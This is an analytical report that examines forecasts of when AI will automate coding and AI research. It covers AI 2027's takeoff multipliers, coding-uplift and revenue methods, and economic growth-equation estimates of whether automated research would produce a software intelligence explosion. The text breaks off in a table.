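In December 2025 the authors disclosed an error in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. For example, halfway to a superhuman coder, progress should have been 1.87 times its normal pace, but the code made it 3.06 times. The error made the model's median about nine months too early. The same month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model and put full coding automation three to five years later, in significant part because it assumed less help from AI beforehand. Help from AI was therefore one of the most important assumptions, and it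 was the subject of the part of the critique that Lifland and Kokotajlo had examined least.

titotal was right that the data couldn't justify this particular curve. But weak support for an early date isn't evidence for a late one. titotal drew six curves that could all arguably fit the data, and they put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

### A forecast without time horizons

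The new model still used time horizons and was still very sensitive to how they grew. It forecast when AI would reach the automated coder milestone, at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI help with coding. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa pointed out in a METR research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, that changing one of the model's 33 parameters could move this date from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Kwa suspected that time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to determine its value.

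His own model has eight parameters and leaves time horizons out. It follows f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

C is computation and S is the efficiency of the software, so CS is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases after that. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, which means that L researchers achieve as much as L / (1 − f) would without AI. If AI can do half the tasks, the staff get twice as much done, and if it can do nine tenths, they get ten times as much done. The rate at which software improves is then:

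S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computation help, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Better software lets AI do more of the tasks, which frees people to improve the software faster.

Kwa made some deliberately cautious assumptions, namely that time horizons don't grow superexponentially, that AI never automates quite all of the research, and that more work on one task can't make up for too little on another. Even so, AI does 99 percent of the research tasks by 2032 in the median run. The date depends most on β and v. Across Kwa's range for v, effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for AI to go from doing half the tasks to doing 73 percent of them.

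This gives some reason to think that automation by the early 2030s doesn't depend on superexponential growth in time horizons. It is weaker independent evidence for the date, because Kwa took his inputs from other timeline models and from asking around, and called them "basically educated guesses". He also thought the model probably couldn't be tested on earlier years, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

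### Coding uplift and revenue

By spring 2026, the best models had also reached the limit of what METR could measure. In May 2026, METR said on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, 50 percent horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. The same model's horizon can therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between these two kinds of task, which is about two years of progress if horizons double every 4.5 months.

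*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave two further reasons not to rely on time horizons alone. It was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed so strongly about superexponential growth that they could get vastly different dates from the same measurements. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require.

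Their preferred method uses coding uplift, which is how much faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In the simple version, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

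The forecast date depends much less on the target uplift than a forecast from time horizons depends on the target horizon. If an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 40 instead of 20, it arrives only about five months later. Today's uplift matters more, and it is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. With a present uplift of 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, the automated coder would arrive in about May 2029, a year later than he calculated.

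The doubling time also relies on staff reports. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would imply a doubling about every two months. The adjusted estimate is 3.5 months, because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because two other researchers thought growth was slower. The full model also makes uplift grow faster as an automated coder gets closer, because it assumes AI will eventually be able to do every coding task.

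The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for how capable models are, and finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. It then guesses what revenue would be when an automated coder arrives. It acknowledges that revenue also depends on other things, such as profit margins and how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. The update gives uplift the most weight, although time horizons are easier to measure.

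Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. He had chosen the inputs before seeing the results, but the authors admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement between three methods is weaker evidence when the same person estimates the uncertain inputs for each.

New evidence soon suggested that AI was speeding up AI progress more than the August forecasts had predicted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR report on 10 November that AI was already making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's estimates were very uncertain, but even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast in August had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The simple models in the November update extrapolate from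 research taste, reported uplift and the share of research that AI has automated, rather than from time horizons.

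## How much automated coders and researchers would speed up AI research

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after coding is automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, why they expected this to take about a year.

They suppose that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and gets no more computation for training after that. They then estimate how long the company's human researchers would need to reach each later milestone without help from AI, and how much AI would speed them up.

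| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Median human-only time to the next milestone | 80 percent range | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (with a separate 15% chance of no gap) | 1.5 to 10 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | November 2027 |
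| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | | April 2028 |

The superhuman AI researcher matches the company's best human researcher, works 30 times as fast, and runs as 30 copies for each researcher at the company. The superintelligent AI researcher is also better than any person. On a logarithmic scale, its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median one. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's is worth nine times the best researcher's. Superintelligence has to meet a similar standard at every cognitive task.

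The multipliers compare the speed of research with and without AI from the same starting point. With a multiplier of 5, progress may still be less than five times as fast as it was in 2024, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for this in their estimates of how long the research would take humans alone.

### Why a hundredfold gain in coding gives a fivefold gain in research

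Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast. A factor of 30 comes from the definition of a superhuman coder, and the rest comes from having many more coders, all as good as the best human. But researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean, and a superhuman coder does little to speed up these steps.

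These slower parts limit the total gain, as they do in METR's simpler model of automation. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes 80 percent of the time in a project and becomes 100 times as fast, the whole project becomes almost five times as fast. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* suggests that engineering work, such as coding and debugging, takes up more of a project than forming hypotheses and planning. This makes a large gain more plausible, although faster coding doesn't shorten an experiment that needs a day on the chips.

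Kokotajlo and Lifland reach their 5 differently. They argue that cheap coding would let a company get more research out of the same chips, and they estimate the gains separately:

| Change | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating the chips on one project at a time | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less computation | 1.2 to 2 times |
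| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain comes from concentrating the chips on one team. Suppose a company gives its most valuable team a fifth of its chips. Giving that team all of them would normally make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit mostly idle while the team wrote code. With superhuman coders, the next experiment is ready soon after the last one finishes, so five times the chips can make the team about five times as fast. The coders also reduce waste by checking experiments for bugs beforehand and stopping them once the result is clear. In 2025, even medium-sized experiments commonly ran overnight with nobody watching.

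Multiplying these estimates gives a median of 5.8, with a 90 percent range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland round the median down to 5. But the gains probably overlap. For example, a company that already stops failed experiments early saves less by making its experiments smaller.

Some evidence suggests that multiplying separate gains overstates the total. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the researchers' estimates for separate gains multiplied to an average of 14, while their direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5. If the 5.8 is too high by the same proportion, a superhuman coder would only about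 double the speed of research.

In Lifland's later model, as he recalled it on AXRP, even unlimited coding labour would make software progress only about 15 times as fast. To go faster, the company would need more computation for experiments or better judgement about which ones to run.

### How the superhuman AI researcher got its 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three ways to estimate the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher. They first extended their list of separate gains, adding, among others, a factor of 2 to 8 for the amount of thought the AIs could put into choosing experiments and a factor of 1.5 to 5 for the quality of that thought. This gave a multiplier of 417, with a 90 percent range of 130 to 1,900. They rejected it because it "feels too high", but acknowledged that their earlier estimate of 5 might also be too high, since they had used the same method to get it.

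Kokotajlo and Lifland began their next estimate by imagining every researcher at the company working 30 times as fast, which would leave each with a thirtieth as much computation per hour of their own working time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60 percent of their present speed with a tenth of the computation. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because they thought researchers at leading companies depended more on computation. They also had an informal Twitter poll with 185 responses, but it asked about having ten times more computation, and the median answer was a speed-up of between 1.2 and 2 times.

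They extended the 40 percent figure to a thirtieth of the computation and got 22 percent. Thirty times 22 percent is about 7, so research would go about seven times as fast. Their formula should have given 26 percent and a multiplier of nearly 8, but this error matters less than the choice of starting figure, since the 60 percent from the poll would have given a multiplier of 14.

They then adjusted the 7 in three steps. They multiplied it by 3 because there would be 30 times as many researchers, estimating the 3 by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do. They multiplied by 2.5 because every copy would be as good as the best human researcher. They then roughly halved the result because the copies would share blind spots, an adjustment they called a wild guess. This gave 26, with a 90 percent range of 8 to 139.

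The factor of 2.5 came from another small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. A real company already has some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that going from the existing mix to a staff who were all as good as the best would give roughly half the gain, which they calculated as the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

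The last estimate used the five Forethought interviews. On average, the interviewees estimated that overall AI progress, including progress from extra chips, would be about 5 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get a figure for software alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5 because the interviewees had imagined copies of ordinary employees. This gave a speedup of 24 times, with a 90 percent range of 5 to 112.

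The answers behind that average varied widely. One researcher thought ten years of progress would take four or five years, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three years. The interviewers found all five researchers through their professional networks and thought their views best represented researchers who expected fairly rapid progress. The interviewers also told them to assume that computation would keep growing at its recent rate, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast holds computation fixed.

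Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25 partly because the results of 26 and 24 were surprisingly close. But both results include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. Without it, the polls and interviews still roughly agree, but each gives about 10. Whether the multiplier is 10 or 25 depends on how much better a company of top researchers would be, and eight people's opinions are weak evidence for that.

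### Extrapolating beyond the best human

For the superintelligent AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland used estimates from the same eight friends. Their median estimate, considering only research taste, was that a company of the best people would progress 3.25 times as fast as one of median people. The superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10. Multiplying 10 by 25 gives the multiplier of 250.

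Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the speedup by another 8 to get 2,000 for superintelligence. Their formula suggested a factor of about 18, but they reduced it because they expected the returns to further research to fall.

These multipliers depend heavily on research taste, because more coding and more copies of the AI would help little once computation for experiments ran short. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite research taste in reply to people who use Amdahl's law to argue against large multipliers. They argue that an AI that chose experiments worth ten times as much would make progress ten times as fast, even if each experiment took as long as before, because waiting time limits the number of experiments and not how much a researcher learns from each.

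They infer that research taste could be much better than the best human's because it varies widely among people and the differences don't seem to shrink near the top. They guess that the best possible choice of experiments would be at least 1,000 times as productive as the best human's. One of the Forethought interviewees thought instead that many people already chose experiments well and that random variation in the results limited how much better anyone could do. The survey of eight can't settle this because it compares only people, so it doesn't show how much better than the best person an AI could be. It is stronger evidence that talent matters than that the multiplier is 250 or 2,000.

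### How long people would take without AI

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the four years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher by considering what the coder might lack:

- They gave a 15 percent chance to the coder already being a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to it.
- They gave a 25 percent chance to the coder needing new training exercises that use no more computation than its earlier training. They thought people would need about two years to build them.
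- They gave a 30 percent chance to the exercises needing much more computation. The company would then have to wait for more efficient algorithms, which they thought would take people about five years.
- They gave a 30 percent chance to the company needing a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far less data. They again guessed about five years, since the field had overcome many similar barriers in the previous decade.

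They estimated the 19 years that follow by assuming diminishing returns. By the time AI matched the median researcher, they estimated, the field would have done the equivalent of ten years of research at the 2025 pace. Matching the best researcher would take 15 years in total, or 1.5 times as much. They assumed that each further improvement as large as the one from median to best would again multiply the total research required by 1.5. The superintelligent AI researcher is two such improvements beyond the best researcher, so it would require 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years of research, which is 19 more than the 15 already done.

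This rule's result depends heavily on the five-year figure. If people could go from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's in one year, the next stage would take 2.3 years. If they needed 25 years, it would take almost 400. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered both possible, which is why their 80 percent range runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

They extended the same rule to superintelligence, with another very uncertain guess about how many steps remained. Because the requirement grows by multiplication, the upper end of the range reaches a million years. They thought this was probably too high, but they could imagine software progress almost stopping before superintelligence if computation for training didn't increase.

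Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were the biggest weakness of the method, because it was hard to know how to ask people about them. He and Kokotajlo had small surveys for the multipliers, but they based the human-only times mostly on their own ideas and rough extrapolation. They also asked professional forecasters about those times.

### From human years to calendar months

If the multiplier stayed at 5, four human-only years would take 0.8 calendar years. But AI keeps improving along the way, and Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the multiplier rises exponentially with progress towards the next milestone. If it rises from m₀ to m₁ over a gap of T human-only years, the gap takes:

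calendar years = T × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 0.4 years. The table compares this simplified reconstruction, which uses only the median inputs, with the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Reconstruction | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
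| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The reconstruction is slightly slower in the first row because it leaves out the 15 percent chance that the coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the calendar time to 0.34 years.

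Work that would take humans alone 118 years is done in a little over ten months. The first four years' worth takes almost half of that time, because the multiplier is still low. The multiplier of 5 therefore affects the length of the median takeoff more than the multiplier of 2,000 does. If the superhuman coder's multiplier were 2 and everything else stayed the same, reaching the superhuman AI researcher would take nearly nine months instead of five.

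Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. That is longer than the three gaps' medians added together, because a gap can exceed its median by much more than it can fall below it. One slow gap can therefore delay the whole takeoff. Their 80 percent range runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The calculation also doesn't include separate time for training the improved systems. The AI Futures Project added that delay to its newer model in 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

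The FutureSearch forecasters expected a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. Three gave a median of one year from there to superintelligent AI researcher, over three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure. Yet they thought people alone would take 11.5 years for that second step, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, so they must have expected AI to speed up the work much less.

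### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up from full automation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Full automation, as they define it, gives a company 900 times as much research labour. Their AIs match the whole staff, while each of AI 2027's superhuman AI researchers matches the best person.

One of their estimates comes from a simple economic model. It assumes that thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the speed of progress by the square root of 30, or about 5.5, because computation for experiments stays the same. Having 30 times as many AIs multiplies it by only another 2.8, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Together, the two changes make software progress about 15 times as fast.

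Davidson and Houlden also use the interviews with five researchers. They double the direct answers to count software alone, which gives 10, and double the product of the separate gains, which gives 28. They get another figure, 21, from AI 2027's calculation by multiplying the 7 for faster researchers by the 3 for more researchers.

They settle on a median of 8, below all four of these figures, and a range of 2 to 32. They give each doubling within that range a 25 percent chance, so a speed-up of 2 to 4 times is as likely as one of 16 to 32. They deliberately chose low figures, partly because weaker AI systems would have found some of the easier improvements before full automation.

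Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 8 is close to AI 2027's, which falls from 25 to 10 without the factor of 2.5 for matching the best researcher. The comparison is rough, because Davidson and Houlden measure the speed-up against the pace of 2020 to 2024, while Kokotajlo and Lifland compare research with and without AI at the same point in time. The agreement also isn't strong confirmation, because Davidson and Houlden took much of their evidence from AI 2027 and the same five interviews.

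Still, they think there is only about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median. Since the starting speeds are so similar, most of this difference must come from how they expect progress to continue after full automation.

### How much rests on intuition

Most of the numbers in AI 2027's takeoff forecast are judgements. In a December 2025 disclaimer, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They had divided the parameters between them and didn't have time to estimate each one independently, so the result was closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

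The surveys provide some outside information, but Kokotajlo and Lifland still had to decide how to use it. They lowered the result of one poll from 60 to 40 percent and discarded the estimate of 417. Both decisions made their forecast takeoff slower, so they weren't simply choosing whatever supported a fast one. But they had no measurements for deciding how large the adjustments should be.

The published date ranges also leave out uncertainty about the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland varied the human-only times in their simulation but kept the multipliers fixed, even though their 90 percent ranges for the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier were 8 to 139 and 5 to 112. In the simplified reconstruction, superintelligence arrives about two years after the superhuman coder if that multiplier is 8, and about four months after if it is 139, assuming the later multipliers change in proportion.

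More cautious multipliers would be 2 for the superhuman coder and 5 for the superhuman AI researcher, with the later multipliers again reduced in proportion. Takeoff would then last about three and a half years, even with the same human-only times. The evidence makes a takeoff of about a year plausible but is too weak to rule out one several times as long.

The AI Futures Project's newer model also relies on judgement. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), only some of its inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo considered it the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusted its predictions of takeoff speed less than its predictions of when coding would be automated.

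## Whether better AI researchers keep the acceleration going

The takeoff forecast for AI 2027 accounts for diminishing returns through guesses about how long people would need for each stage of the research. Most other forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use an equation from the economics of growth, and Kwa's timeline model uses a closely related one. A forecaster can use this equation to work out what must be true for progress to keep speeding up after AI takes over the research, and look for evidence of it in the history of AI.

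### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, usually measured by its efficiency, as in the formula for effective compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is the amount of research labour, and λ (lambda) determines how much extra labour helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. β (beta), as in Kwa's model, determines how quickly improvements get harder to find.

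Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

Better software raises the bottom of this fraction, so growth slows down if the research staff stays the same size. So far, AI companies have kept growth up by hiring more researchers. Under full automation, better software raises the top of the fraction as well. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. The growth rate becomes:

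growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate of A rises with A if λ is greater than β. Forecasters usually express this condition through the ratio r = λ / β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research behind it doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of quality takes twice as much research as the last, which a workforce that has also doubled can do in the same time.

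### Progress on either side of 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

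Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes two researchers three months, and the third takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half and the third takes just over a month. Taken literally, this example produces infinitely many doublings within eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the explosive case the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

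Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a company whose AI researchers take a month to double the quality of its software for the first time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They very roughly compare this with the yearly improvement of the best AI systems in 2025, including gains from more chips. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

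### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r before anyone has automated AI research if they assume λ and β will be the same for AI researchers as for people. If software quality and research labour have both grown at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a study in which the typical algorithm for large computing problems became 28 percent more efficient each year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year over a similar period, which gives an r of about 4.

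They also collect estimates by Epoch AI for particular fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90 percent range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solving logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these to advanced AI. The measurements leave out gains from better fine-tuning and tools, as well as the new abilities that software research gives AI. Eth and Davidson think each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two, so their best guess for r is 1 to 4. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing, and conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it.

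In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for three fields. They counted the papers published in each field as a stand-in for research labour and compared those counts with how quickly AI training had become more efficient.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
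| Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Two of the three intervals extend below 1. The interval for language models, the most relevant field, is entirely above 1. But it depends on the equation being right and on papers being a good measure of research.

Measuring research by staff and spending on computation, rather than by papers, gives a lower r for language models. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computation about 3.7-fold. They estimated that software efficiency grew about threefold a year. If computation counts for two thirds of the research input and staff for one third, roughly as in OpenAI's spending, r is about 0.96, which is half the estimate from counting papers and just below the threshold.

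Both figures cover a period when the computation used for research was growing. To correct for a fixed supply of computation, Ho and Whitfill divide r by three in their baseline case, which would bring all their estimates below 1.

### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate rises with A^0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software research takes to double training efficiency.

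Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the time:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at the 2026 pace would take about five weeks. The next table compares this case with r = 1 and r = 0.727, the bottom of the interval for computer vision. All three cases have the same λ and first doubling.

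| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.727 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 9.3 months |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 4.5 months | 13.4 months |
| All four | 13 months | 18 months | 34 months |

After 17 months, software is almost 500 times as good in the first case and about six times as good in the last. The outcome therefore varies widely across values of r that the data on a single field can't rule out.

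The 17-month estimate is conservative in one respect, because it starts from the present pace of progress and leaves out the jump in research labour when AI takes over the research. If the first doubling took an eighth as long, in line with the median speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expect from full automation, so would every later doubling. The whole process would then take about two months, ignoring the time needed to train new models.

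The λ value of 1.40 makes the calculation look less cautious. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, with no loss from researchers getting in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio r is more reliable than λ or β alone, because the data can't determine either of those well.

But r determines only whether progress accelerates, and the speed of the acceleration also depends on λ. Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6 to allow for duplicated work. With that value and the same r of 1.39, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about three years instead of 17 months. Software would first have to become about a million times as good, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation, so progress would be much more likely to reach the limits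 of what software can do before then.

### What could bias the estimates

The companies and universities in these studies had rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only when trained with a lot of it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings much larger gains at large scale than at small scale. A study that credits all of these gains to research effort counts some of the growth in computing power as software progress, so its estimate of r is too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

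Davidson and Houlden tried to measure this effect. Epoch AI had found that training for image recognition doubled in efficiency every nine months. OpenAI had found a doubling time of 16 months in a study that held performance fixed, which largely excludes gains that only appear at larger scales. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied r by 9/16. This is a big correction to base on just two studies of image recognition.

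Counting papers or their authors introduces an error that could make the estimate of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use "residual connections", an idea that draws heavily on computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the research behind these models. Leaving researchers out doesn't affect the estimate if their numbers grow as quickly as those of the researchers counted. But universities have probably added researchers and chips more slowly than AI companies have. Including universities in the OpenAI estimate would therefore lower the measured growth of research input and raise r, possibly back above 1.

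Measurements of software quality are also poor. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of improvement, so they had to assume progress was steady. They suspect progress may have sped up when companies began training models to reason at length. They also don't know how much of the improvement came from better training data. If most of it did, they would think a software explosion less likely, although AI could also help produce and filter data.

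Even with accurate data, the equation would probably exaggerate the gains from a sudden, huge increase in researchers, because it sets no limit on how many can usefully work at once. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. A software explosion would multiply the research workforce many times over within months, and nobody has observed a research field growing that fast.

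### More copies or more capable ones

The step from A to E is simplest when better software only makes AI cheaper to run. But most people expect an intelligence explosion to produce smarter AI, and it is much less clear how many extra researchers a smarter AI equals. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little.

The true r could be higher or lower than the estimates. Chan and colleagues suggest that mediocre researchers, however many there are, may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability add more to the workforce than the equation assumes, and r would be higher. But Ho and Whitfill think that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, in which case an r based on intelligence would be lower.

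Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. People do the remaining tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit the pace of the research as a whole. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Both have to improve quickly enough for an explosion, and the slower of the two determines how progress accelerates.

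Each has its own version of r:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research labour

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. An explosion requires both ratios to be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

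He estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to more computation. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. With a σ of 0.61, he estimates capability returns of 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

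Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their ranges. Both ratios were above 1 in 49 percent of the runs. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of the runs.

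The efficiency figure is also the hardest to estimate. Its main source is a study of the prices of openly available models, which estimates how much less computation they need each year to reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science. The central estimate is 3.2 times less, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates of training efficiency to get his figure of 2.5. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest growth.

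His measure of research labour leaves out people who work elsewhere, a weakness Ho and Whitfill also found in theirs. Across his range for the growth of research labour, the central estimate of efficiency returns varies from 0.8 to 1.4. The capability figure depends on treating METR's tasks as a fair sample of AI research, but it would take a much larger error to bring it below 1.

Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, since people always keep some share of the tasks. It also leaves out the computation needed for experiments and treats AI that is better than the best human at a task only as more efficient at it. Much of the late acceleration in AI 2027 comes from superhuman research taste, so a low efficiency figure doesn't rule out the kind of explosion it describes.

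### How far software could improve

Even if r starts well above 1, it has to fall eventually, because better algorithms can get only so much performance out of the same hardware. For example, no algorithm will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a human expert. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore estimates both the starting value of r and how far software is from its limits.

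For the starting value, Davidson and Houlden begin with Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjust it in steps:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
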